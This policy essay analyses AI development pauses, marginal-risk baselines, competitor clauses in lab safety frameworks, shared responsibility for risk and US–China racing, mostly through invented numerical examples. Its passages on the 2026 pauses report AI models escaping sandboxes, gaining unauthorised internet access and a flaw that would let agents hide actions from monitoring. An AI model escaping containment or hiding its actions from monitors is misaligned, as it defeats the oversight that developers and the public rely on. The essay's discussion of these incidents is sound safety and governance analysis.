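The date of a pause can therefore matter more than its length. On these figures, an extra year before the system exists would cut the final risk by 5 percent, for example from 20 percent to 19 percent. The first year after it exists cuts the risk by 43 percent, from 39 percent to 22 percent.

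Bostrom also considers what people should do if they could speed up the early period. In the same scenario, they should skip the five years, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of the default date. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would be 26 percent instead of 20, but launching earlier is still better in the model because fewer people die waiting.

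This advice relies on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the late burst of safety progress would be just as large if people rushed to reach it, even though the early years might produce the tools and trained researchers that make the burst possible. The second is that whoever has the system can pause. A company with a four-month lead may have time to reduce the risk from 39 to 27 percent, but not to 20.

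If ordinary death rates fell to their post-launch level as soon as the system existed, the best pause in this scenario would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in death rates is more likely at that point than a sudden fall, because near-superintelligent systems could help people make biological weapons or start a war, while new medicines need years of trials.

He also models safety tests. In the main model, people know how risky the system is, but in the testing model they start out unsure. Comparing the two directly would mix the effect of testing with the effect of being unsure, so Bostrom uses a baseline in which people are equally unsure but run no tests. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, testing shortens the wait by two years, because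 good results let people launch sooner.

### When only the leader stops

In these models, a single decision-maker controls the launch, but in practice several companies train AI systems, and one of them can stop without slowing overall AI progress much.

The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached. Suppose the leader stops for 12 months and a follower four months behind continues at its usual pace. The table measures capability in months of ordinary progress, starting from the leader's level when it stops.

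| Month | Leader | Follower | Frontier | Frontier without the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 16 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 16 |

The frontier stands still for four months and then moves on, so it slips by four months although the leader stopped for twelve. In general, if the leader pauses for $D$ months and the follower is $g$ months behind, the slip is

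$$\min(D, g).$$

If the leading company is four months ahead and pauses for a year while its closest competitor continues, AI arrives four months later. A forecaster who assumes a one-year delay overstates the effect by a factor of three. The leader still loses a full year relative to its competitor, going from four months ahead to eight months behind.

Four months is the maximum delay only if the follower keeps up its usual pace. It may slow down if it has been copying the leader's methods or training on the leader's outputs. Suppose it takes four months to reach the point where the leader stopped, then moves at half speed because it has nobody to copy. Twelve months after the leader stopped, the follower will be past that point by only four months of progress at the usual pace, and the frontier will be eight months behind where it would have been. The delay could be less than four months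 if the leader's engineers and customers move to the follower and speed it up.

For a group of companies that pause together, $g$ is the distance to the nearest developer outside the group. Those outsiders may include developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. If that lag still held, and if the open-weight developers could keep going at full speed by themselves, a year's pause by all the closed developers would delay the frontier by about three months. But we can't tell from a lag in benchmark scores whether a developer could lead. A company may be three months behind because it is nearly as good at research, or because it takes three months to imitate others.

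### The pauses of 2026

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and a longer hold, until 28 August, on the company's largest planned training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes narrower measures. The company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using some of its riskier training environments.

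OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, this pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and ended on 1 October.

By the formula above, an 11-day pause delays the frontier by at most 11 days, and by less if a rival was less than 11 days behind. Adding the two weeks in August raises the maximum to 25 days. The actual delay was probably shorter, because OpenAI's staff could keep planning experiments and preparing data while the training runs were idle. These pauses are therefore weak evidence about a world with slower AI progress, but they do show that a leading company can pause briefly without being legally required to.

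The September pause is better evidence of how much safety work a company can do in a few days with its own system at hand. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. This looks a little like the burst of progress Bostrom expects late in development, although finding software flaws falls far short of making a superintelligence safe.

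We don't know how much of this work needed a pause. OpenAI could have run the same tests while training continued, as it presumably does with other security work, so the right baseline includes the testing it would have done anyway. Against that baseline, the pause may only have sped up the work and made another escape less likely in the meantime.

The company's fixes did not settle the matter either. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review on 22 October. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

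### "An extra year or two"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a much larger delay. In September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for "an extra year or two". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working within the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* also calls for a slower pace.

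Outside evaluators could make a pause easier to verify, but they don't delay anything by themselves. To delay the frontier by a year or two, an agreement would have to include or slow every developer that is less than that far behind and able to progress alone. If the nearest developer outside the agreement were six months behind, a two-year pause would delay the frontier by six months, and that developer would lead for the remaining 18 months. So nearly all of the delay would have to come from the second and third steps, which Anthropic can't take by itself.

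According to the news outlet ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. The argument is fair if the danger comes from particular models that a careful company can hold back. It is weaker if the danger comes from the pace of the whole industry, since one company's delay can easily have no effect on the frontier.

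The more serious case against an extra year is that people would die during it. If superintelligence would have prevented all 62 million deaths in a year, a one-year delay would lead to up to 62 million more deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, counting only people now alive, so the delay saves lives overall if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 points. Safety progress during the year would have to reduce the risk by 4 percent of its starting level if that level is 20 percent, and by about 40 percent if it is 2 percent. The required reduction is smaller if superintelligence would take years to cure anything or if future generations count, and larger if the delay would let a more careless developer take the lead.

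## Comparing a developer's choice with what other developers would do

A company planning a dangerous AI system can argue that if it doesn't build the system, someone else will. This is a claim about the baseline, meaning what would happen without the company's system. If a competitor would build the same system on the same date with the same care, the company's decision makes no difference to the risk. But people who use this argument seldom say how likely the replacement is, how soon it would come or how careful the other developer would be. They also tend to assume that their own choice doesn't affect these things.

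### If someone else would build it

Suppose that only the first system of its kind can cause a catastrophe. If the company builds it, the chance of catastrophe is $p$. If the company declines, another developer builds it with probability $q$, and the chance of catastrophe is then $r$. The effect of the company's decision to build is

$$p - qr.$$

The table uses invented figures and sets $p$ at 10 percent.

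| Chance that another developer builds it | Risk if that developer does | Risk if the company declines | Effect of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 80% | 10% | 8% | +2 points |
| 80% | 16% | 12.8% | −2.8 points |
| 50% | 16% | 8% | +2 points |

The argument that "someone else will" build a system implies that building it has no effect on risk only if the other developer is certain to build it and would be equally careful. If the other developer is only likely to build it, going ahead adds to the risk unless that developer is more dangerous. A careful company can reduce the risk by building, but it has to show that a replacement is probable and would be much worse.

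The effect of building a system also depends on how much later a competitor would have built it. Suppose a competitor would certainly build it with equal care, but two years later, and safety research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year in the meantime. The risk would then be about 8 percent instead of 10, so building now adds about 2 percentage points. If the competitor is only four months behind, building now adds about a third of a point.

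The formula treats $p$ as fixed, but a company may have to take more risks to stay ahead. If that makes it no more careful than its competitors, it can't use its greater caution to justify racing. In the third row, building lowers the risk by 2.8 points. But if the company has to cut its testing short to finish first, and $p$ rises to 14 percent, building raises the risk by 1.2 points.

The company's choice can also affect $q$. If it refuses, its engineers might join a competitor and make the replacement more likely, or its refusal might persuade other developers to hold back. If refusing lowers $q$ from 80 to 60 percent in the third row, the baseline risk falls to 9.6 percent, and building with a $p$ of 10 percent adds 0.4 percentage points. The company needs to estimate the chance that someone builds the system after it refuses, which may differ from the chance that someone is building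 it now. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators suggests that one company's restraint can influence others, although admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a system.

The most doubtful assumption is that the company's system would keep the competitor's from being built or from mattering. A researcher who takes a job does keep someone else from filling it, but in a market the second developer usually launches anyway. In the third row, if the company's choice doesn't affect how likely the competitor's system is to appear or how dangerous it is, and the two risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 21.5 percent if the company builds and 12.8 percent if it doesn't, so building adds 8.7 percentage points instead of removing 2.8. Anyone who argues that a careful company should build first therefore has to explain how coming first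 makes the other system safer.

Companies gain from believing that $q$ is high, so outsiders should want evidence. A competitor that has the chips and money and has started training is better evidence than a small gap in test scores.

### Marginal risk before and after AI

The same comparison arises when a company decides whether to release a model it has already built. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies it to open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. The paper defines marginal risk as the extra risk from deliberate misuse that open models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. A model's ability to explain how to write a scam email is little evidence of marginal risk, because a search engine can find such explanations too.

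Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, disinformation and scams, and found that most studies didn't clearly estimate marginal risk. They thought this explained some of the disagreement about these risks, since researchers had analysed different parts of the problem under different assumptions. They concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to estimate the marginal risk of several kinds of misuse, and warned that the risk would change as models and society's defences developed. Their conclusion was about the models of early 2024, and today's are far more capable, so only their method still applies.

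The definition includes two baselines, closed models and web search, that have since diverged. An open model that matches the best closed ones may add little compared with them but a great deal compared with web search. Equally capable models can also pose different risks, because the owner of a closed model can cut off a user or withdraw the model, whereas nobody can recall downloaded weights. An open model therefore stays in every later baseline, but a closed one belongs there only as long as its owner offers it.

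Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, named two baselines. A pre-AI baseline contains no modern AI systems, or only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline contains the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers' safety frameworks were inconsistent about which baseline they used. They also worried about a shift towards post-AI baselines, because each new model can look safe compared with existing ones while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

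To use invented figures, suppose developers may release any model that adds no more than one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. Ten models are then released, each adding half a point of risk compared with the best model available at the time.

| Release | Risk added to the best model available | Risk added to the 2023 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2nd | 0.5 points | 1.0 points |
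| 3rd | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 5th | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10th | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |

All ten releases stay within the limit, although together they add five points. A single model that added five points would exceed it, so a developer could get around the limit by building up to a dangerous model in small releases. This works because each release raises the baseline for the next one, and nothing in the rule lowers it.

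With a 2023 baseline, the same one-point limit would stop the third release. Its developer could fairly complain that the release adds no more risk than either of the first two and was stopped only because it came later. A company acting alone can't remove the risk that earlier models created. A limit on total risk therefore suits someone with authority over all the developers, who could make them share the permitted risk or withdraw older models.

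Figures based on 2023 can't be added up across companies. If three companies release equally capable models, and a misuser needs only one of them, each company might report an increase of 5 points over 2023, but the total increase would still be 5, not 15. Compared with the models already out, the first release would add 5 points and the other two would add nothing. The 2023 baseline also leaves out changes that would have happened since then without better AI, including new vaccines and computer defences, and other technology that would have made attacks easier.

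Chen and Alaga recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. A company could publish both the post-AI figure, which would help it decide about its own release, and the pre-AI figure, so that everyone else can see how the releases are adding to the combined risk.

### Competitors in the safety frameworks

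By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. At least six of the thirteen referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

| Company and date of framework | How other models could matter |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures |
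| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer's dangerous model lacked comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It could adjust security if public models had similar capabilities and weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | It treated a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considered what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
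| Amazon, February 2025 | It considered what a model adds to public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

The wording of these tests matters. Amazon's "existing tools" may or may not include other AI models. If two companies each had a model that would enable the same attack, Meta's test, read literally, would make neither model critical, because the attack could still happen with the other one. Williams and colleagues note that Meta didn't explain how it applies the test.

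OpenAI attached the most conditions. It would have to rigorously confirm the competitor's conduct, judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the laxest company, but the laxest company could still influence how far OpenAI's safeguards can fall.

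There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If a terrorist can already use an equally capable model without safeguards, keeping strict safeguards on a second model may protect nobody, and the money spent on them might do more good elsewhere. Williams and colleagues describe three steps that a company must pass to rely on this reasoning.

1. Establish that the other model has exceeded a capability threshold.
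2. Establish that it lacks equivalent safeguards.
3. Establish that weakening one's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

Companies find the first step difficult even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections, it was still determining whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. For a competitor's model, a company may have only press releases and test results that aren't comparable. The second step is no easier, because developers keep some safeguards secret, and testing a model from outside may not reveal what its developer did before release. If a company had an 80 percent chance of getting each step right, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time. The errors would probably be biased, since a company under commercial pressure has reasons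 to overestimate its rival's capabilities and underestimate its safeguards.

Whether the third step can succeed depends on the kind of harm. In their brief, Williams and colleagues write that matching a laxer rival adds no risk of deliberate misuse only if bad actors know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from having both. They consider the first two conditions questionable. They think the third is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can be more useful together.

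Suppose 100 people would misuse a model if they could, and 60 of them know about the laxer model and can run it. The other 40 only know how to use the famous company's chatbot. If that company drops its safeguards to match, the number of people who can get dangerous help rises from 60 to 100, even though the two models are equally capable. A model without safeguards was already available, but the company would be wrong to conclude that its own change added nothing.

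Accidents more clearly add to the harm that competitors' models cause. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, and a competitor's bad chatbot doesn't protect them. The risk of systems escaping human control also adds up. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 1.99 percent. Escaped systems might also cooperate, which would increase the danger. A clause that refers to competitors is therefore easier to defend for stolen or misused models than for models that act dangerously by themselves.

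Even accurate assessments could lead to worse standards. One careless developer could cause several others to cut their safeguards quickly, which Williams and colleagues call a race to the bottom. Standards could also slip slowly through the ratchet described earlier, as each company accepts a small increase in risk that looks harmless by itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of such "risk creep."

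Other industries also compare new technology with existing technology, but often as a minimum standard. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Biology laboratories are a closer parallel to the AI companies' reasoning, since one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus. However, these laboratories operate under strict outside supervision.

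### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version lists the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do, and separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to take alone.

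Anthropic's reason is a collective-action problem, in which several parties need to act together to get a good result. The total risk depends on all developers. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and serve the public. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

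This is the argument in the third row of the first table, where a careful company reduces the risk by staying in. It holds only if others would carry on and be less careful, and if Anthropic could keep up while remaining more careful. It also needs a way for Anthropic's presence to make the others' systems less dangerous, such as safety research that others copy or influence on legislation. Both are plausible, but whether staying in does more good than harm depends on how much they reduce the risk, which Anthropic doesn't estimate.

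A footnote defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that Anthropic's risks are relatively lower in view of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable assumes that Anthropic's choices don't affect them. That is true of a competitor's model that is already available for download, but not of one the competitor is rushing to finish because Anthropic is about to launch.

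The policy limits how Anthropic can use this reasoning. If the industry as a whole poses a high risk and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how that affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk other developers have created. Readers would then get an assessment of both the total and the marginal risk.

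One threshold, for help developing new chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential, uses a fixed baseline. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would "otherwise" require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Because this baseline doesn't move when models improve, ten small improvements are counted together. The threshold for help with known kinds of weapons covers models that "significantly help" people with basic technical training, but it gives no baseline date. A company could read that as help beyond what last month's models already gave, so the same footnote would be useful there too.

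A table in an appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. There, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, for example by doubling the rate of progress.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Show by strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed while its lead is significant |
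| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires a delay if Anthropic has a close competitor with weak safeguards, which is the situation that led to the change of policy. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to its leaders at the time. Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic can't tell how close or how careful its competitors are, and it expects this to be true in many cases.

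Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new version, has defended it at length. He thinks the old policy would soon have required security against the most capable states, which he believes no AI company could achieve without stopping, or nearly stopping, development for years. Because crossing a threshold would have been so disruptive, staff had a reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed it, and this distorted their assessments of risk. He also expects that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look alarmist in the current political climate and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He argues that a company is more credible in asking everyone to slow down when it seems likely to win.

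Karnofsky's argument is partly about replacement. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party would prefer joint restraint to a race, because he thinks some companies near the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a refusal by Anthropic wouldn't lower $q$ and might raise it. The pauses of 2026 were too short to test this, since competitors had only days or weeks to exploit them. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but he objects to promising it in advance because he doubts that anyone can specify those circumstances well.

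Williams and Freund reach a mixed verdict in a second GovAI analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Their first reaction was negative. They thought that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting high risk while justifying deployment would alarm people less than a real pause. They also worried that other companies would weaken their promises and cite Anthropic as an excuse. They add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

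Williams and Freund became more positive on closer reading. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and an escape clause already made its old promise to pause conditional. Keeping the promise and then invoking the clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer honesty about the constraints, along with the new risk reports, which also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. But outside review is required only in narrow cases, so the company still mostly evaluates itself.

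The most important change may be to Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information about competitors, the two rules could lead to the same safeguards. But a company that can't tell what its competitors are doing keeps the safeguards it started with, and Anthropic's are now weaker.

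### OpenAI and Google DeepMind in late 2026

The April 2025 clause may not last. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it judged that its model Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company said it was working on a framework for this.

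Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since proposed common standards under which developers would show they have sufficient safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed capability threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they want these standards so that developers who take more precautions don't suffer commercially. They cite OpenAI's pause in September, which they say hurt the company competitively. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it chose to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents.

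OpenAI's pause is weak evidence against the idea that competition leaves a company no choice. A company that acted strictly on the argument that "someone else will" would not have stopped without knowing what its competitors were doing. But the pause was short, and OpenAI had its own reasons to stop after a model gained unauthorised internet access.

Shared thresholds would help with the first step of GovAI's test, deciding whether another company's model is dangerous. OpenAI suggests basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. InfoCom reports that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged both problems. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because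 they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that pacing the frontier will need both collective action by laboratories and intervention by governments.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but the new version still said that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that version 3.1, from April 2026, was still the newest edition in late September. According to a footnote in version 3.1, Google measures the help a model gives to attackers "relative to a baseline without generative AI". This pre-AI baseline stops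 the ratchet when Google decides whether a model is dangerous. The ratchet could return at the next stage if Google let its security depend on weaker security elsewhere, as version 3.0 allowed.

For now, version 3.1 recommends stronger security than before for models that cross the thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. This and Anthropic's decision to keep its existing safeguards suggest that competition has so far weakened promises about the future more than current protections. That is only modestly reassuring, because the promises were about more dangerous models than today's.

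Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has also proposed a common standards body. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the review might later become compulsory. It would cover every frontier model, open or closed, from any country. Wide coverage matters because if a standard leaves out one capable developer, the baseline for every other developer's choice still includes what that developer would do without the standard.

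### Who is responsible when each makes little difference

Suppose three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building a dangerous system, independently of each other, and whichever system comes first has a 90 percent chance of ending in disaster. The chance that nobody builds one is $0.2^3$, or 0.8 percent, so the chance of disaster is

$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.2^3) = 89.3\%.$$

With only two of the developers, the risk would be $0.9 \times (1 - 0.2^2)$, or 86.4 percent. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that it adds only 2.9 percentage points by taking part, given that the other two carry on. The three contributions add up to less than 9 points of the 89 percent risk, so about 80 points are attributed to no developer.

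Philosophers have discussed this pattern for decades. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover imagines 100 bandits who raid a village and each eat a different villager's lunch of 100 beans. The following week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but now each bandit can say he made no noticeable difference to anyone. Glover thinks this excuse is absurd. He argues that if it takes 100 such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it.

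Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a chapter on mistakes in moral mathematics, and one related mistake it discusses is considering only the effects of single acts. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shooter made his death any more certain, yet together they killed him. Parfit concludes that an act which harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The developers are in much the same position, because none of them can reduce the risk by more than 2.9 points alone, but together they could remove all of it.

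| Who withdraws | Remaining risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 89.3% | 0 |
| One developer | 86.4% | 2.9 points |
| Two developers | 72.0% | 17.3 points |
| All three | 0% | 89.3 points |

Two developers who withdraw together achieve six times as much as one who withdraws alone, which is why the companies call for common standards.

The 2.9-point reduction also depends on the other two developers ignoring the withdrawal. If the withdrawal led them to take more care, so that each had a 60 percent chance of building a dangerous system instead of 80 percent, the risk would fall to 75.6 percent. That is a reduction of 13.7 points, almost five times as much.

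Sometimes people need to divide the whole risk among the developers, for instance to decide how much each should pay into a compensation fund. The contributions of 2.9 points don't work for this because they leave out most of the risk. In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a method whose shares always add up to the total. It treats the developers as joining one at a time and measures how much risk each adds.

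| Place in the order | Risk before joining | Risk after joining | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 72.0% | 72.0 points |
| Second | 72.0% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Third | 86.4% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The order is arbitrary, so the method averages over all possible orders. Each developer comes first, second and third equally often, and its Shapley value is the average of 72.0, 14.4 and 2.9, which is 29.8 points. In general, if $v(S)$ is the risk when only the developers in a group $S$ take part, then out of $n$ developers the share of developer $i$ is

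$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where the sum covers every group that doesn't contain $i$, including the empty one.

Developers that pose different risks have different shares of the total. If one of the three has only a 20 percent chance of building a dangerous system, the total risk is 87.1 percent. The careful developer's share is 7.4 points, and each of the others has 39.8. Being careful therefore lowers a developer's share a great deal, but it lowers the total risk by only about two points because the other two developers are still there.

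Williams and colleagues give a legal case with the same structure. A worker has been exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that he would have become ill even without the exposure at that mine. Some courts would nevertheless hold every owner liable for failing to protect him, and Shapley's method would give each a one-fifth share. A court might take the same view of an AI developer that lowers its safeguards because a rival has none, particularly if the developer had earlier acknowledged the risk in its own safety framework.

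Shapley values are a poor guide to what any one party should do, though. Parfit gives an example in which 100 miners are trapped, and any four of five available rescuers can save them. One of the five could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. Her Shapley value for the mine rescue is 20 lives, which is more than ten, but the five save 100 people in total if she joins and 110 if she goes elsewhere. A developer considering withdrawal should likewise use the 2.9 points, or the 13.7 if others would follow its example. Its share of 29.8 points is relevant to what it owes, and the full 89.3 is relevant to what all three could achieve by agreement.

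## Comparing with a rival state that builds it first

A government considering slowing down its own AI companies has to estimate how a rival state would respond. In American debates the rival is nearly always China. People who argue for racing tend to assume that China would continue at full speed whatever the United States did, while their opponents tend to assume that China would slow down too. Because of this difference, the two sides can reach opposite conclusions even if they agree about everything else.

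### What the rival does if one side holds back

Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if the home country leads without hurrying and 20 percent if the rival does the same. Hurrying adds 5 percentage points to either figure. If the home country hurries, the rival hurries too, and the home country has a 70 percent chance of leading. If the home country holds back, its chance of leading falls to 30 percent.

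| What the two countries do | Home country's chance of leading | Risk if it leads | Risk if the rival leads | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 70% | 15% | 25% | 18% |
| Home country holds back, rival hurries anyway | 30% | 10% | 25% | 20.5% |
| Home country holds back, rival eases off | 30% | 10% | 20% | 17% |
| Both hold back under an agreement | 50% | 10% | 20% | 15% |

Racing lowers the risk by 2.5 points compared with the second row, but raises it by 1 point compared with the third and by 3 compared with the fourth. In the third row, the rival keeps the advantage it gained when the home country held back, but it stops cutting corners. A rival might do this if it had been hurrying mainly because it feared losing.

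Let $p$ be the home country's chance of leading if it races and $q$ its chance if it holds back. Let $d$ be the extra risk when the rival leads, $h$ the risk that hurrying adds, and $s$ the probability that the rival eases off if the home country does. Racing instead of holding back then changes the risk by

$$h\,[\,q+(1-q)\,s\,]-(p-q)\,d.$$

The first term is the harm from the extra haste that racing causes, and the second is the benefit of being more likely to lead, here 4 points. If the rival would hurry anyway ($s=0$), the harm is only 1.5 points, because racing adds haste only in the cases where the home country would have led without it. If the rival would certainly have eased off ($s=1$), racing also causes the rival's haste, and the harm is 5 points. The two terms are equal when $s$ is about 71 percent. On these figures, someone who puts $s$ at 30 percent should favour racing, and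 someone who puts it at 90 percent should oppose it.

The rival's response doesn't always decide the matter. If $d$ were under 3.75 points, holding back would be safer whatever the rival did, and if $d$ were over 12.5, racing would be safer than holding back alone. (The figures cover only catastrophe, and leave aside whose rule would be worse for people who survive.)

No government can choose the fourth row by itself, but it can propose an agreement. If the rival has a 1 in 4 chance of accepting, and both countries otherwise race as before, the expected risk is 17.25 percent instead of 18. Making the offer is worthwhile unless the negotiations add more than 0.75 percentage points to the risk. The rival might also sign and then cheat. If the home country doesn't notice and keeps its word, the risk is 20.5 percent, as in the second row. The agreement is still better than racing if the chance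 of such cheating is below about 55 percent, so verification doesn't have to be perfect.

Analysts could look for evidence about $s$ in the rival's budgets, chip orders and training runs. If Chinese spending jumps after American announcements, American haste is probably causing some of the Chinese haste. If the spending follows a plan that officials fixed years earlier, American racing or restraint is unlikely to change it much. The best test would be for the leading American developers to pause for several months while outsiders tracked what Chinese developers did. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September was far too short to serve as this test.

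### Two kinds of dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their own survival first. On these assumptions, a state that expects to lose has a reason to attack or sabotage the leader before it finishes. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would increase three dangers: conflict between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy.

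In the example, counting the added risk from war could make holding back the safer choice even if the rival would hurry regardless. Racing is only 2.5 points safer in that case, so it would lose its advantage if it added more than 2.5 points of risk from war.

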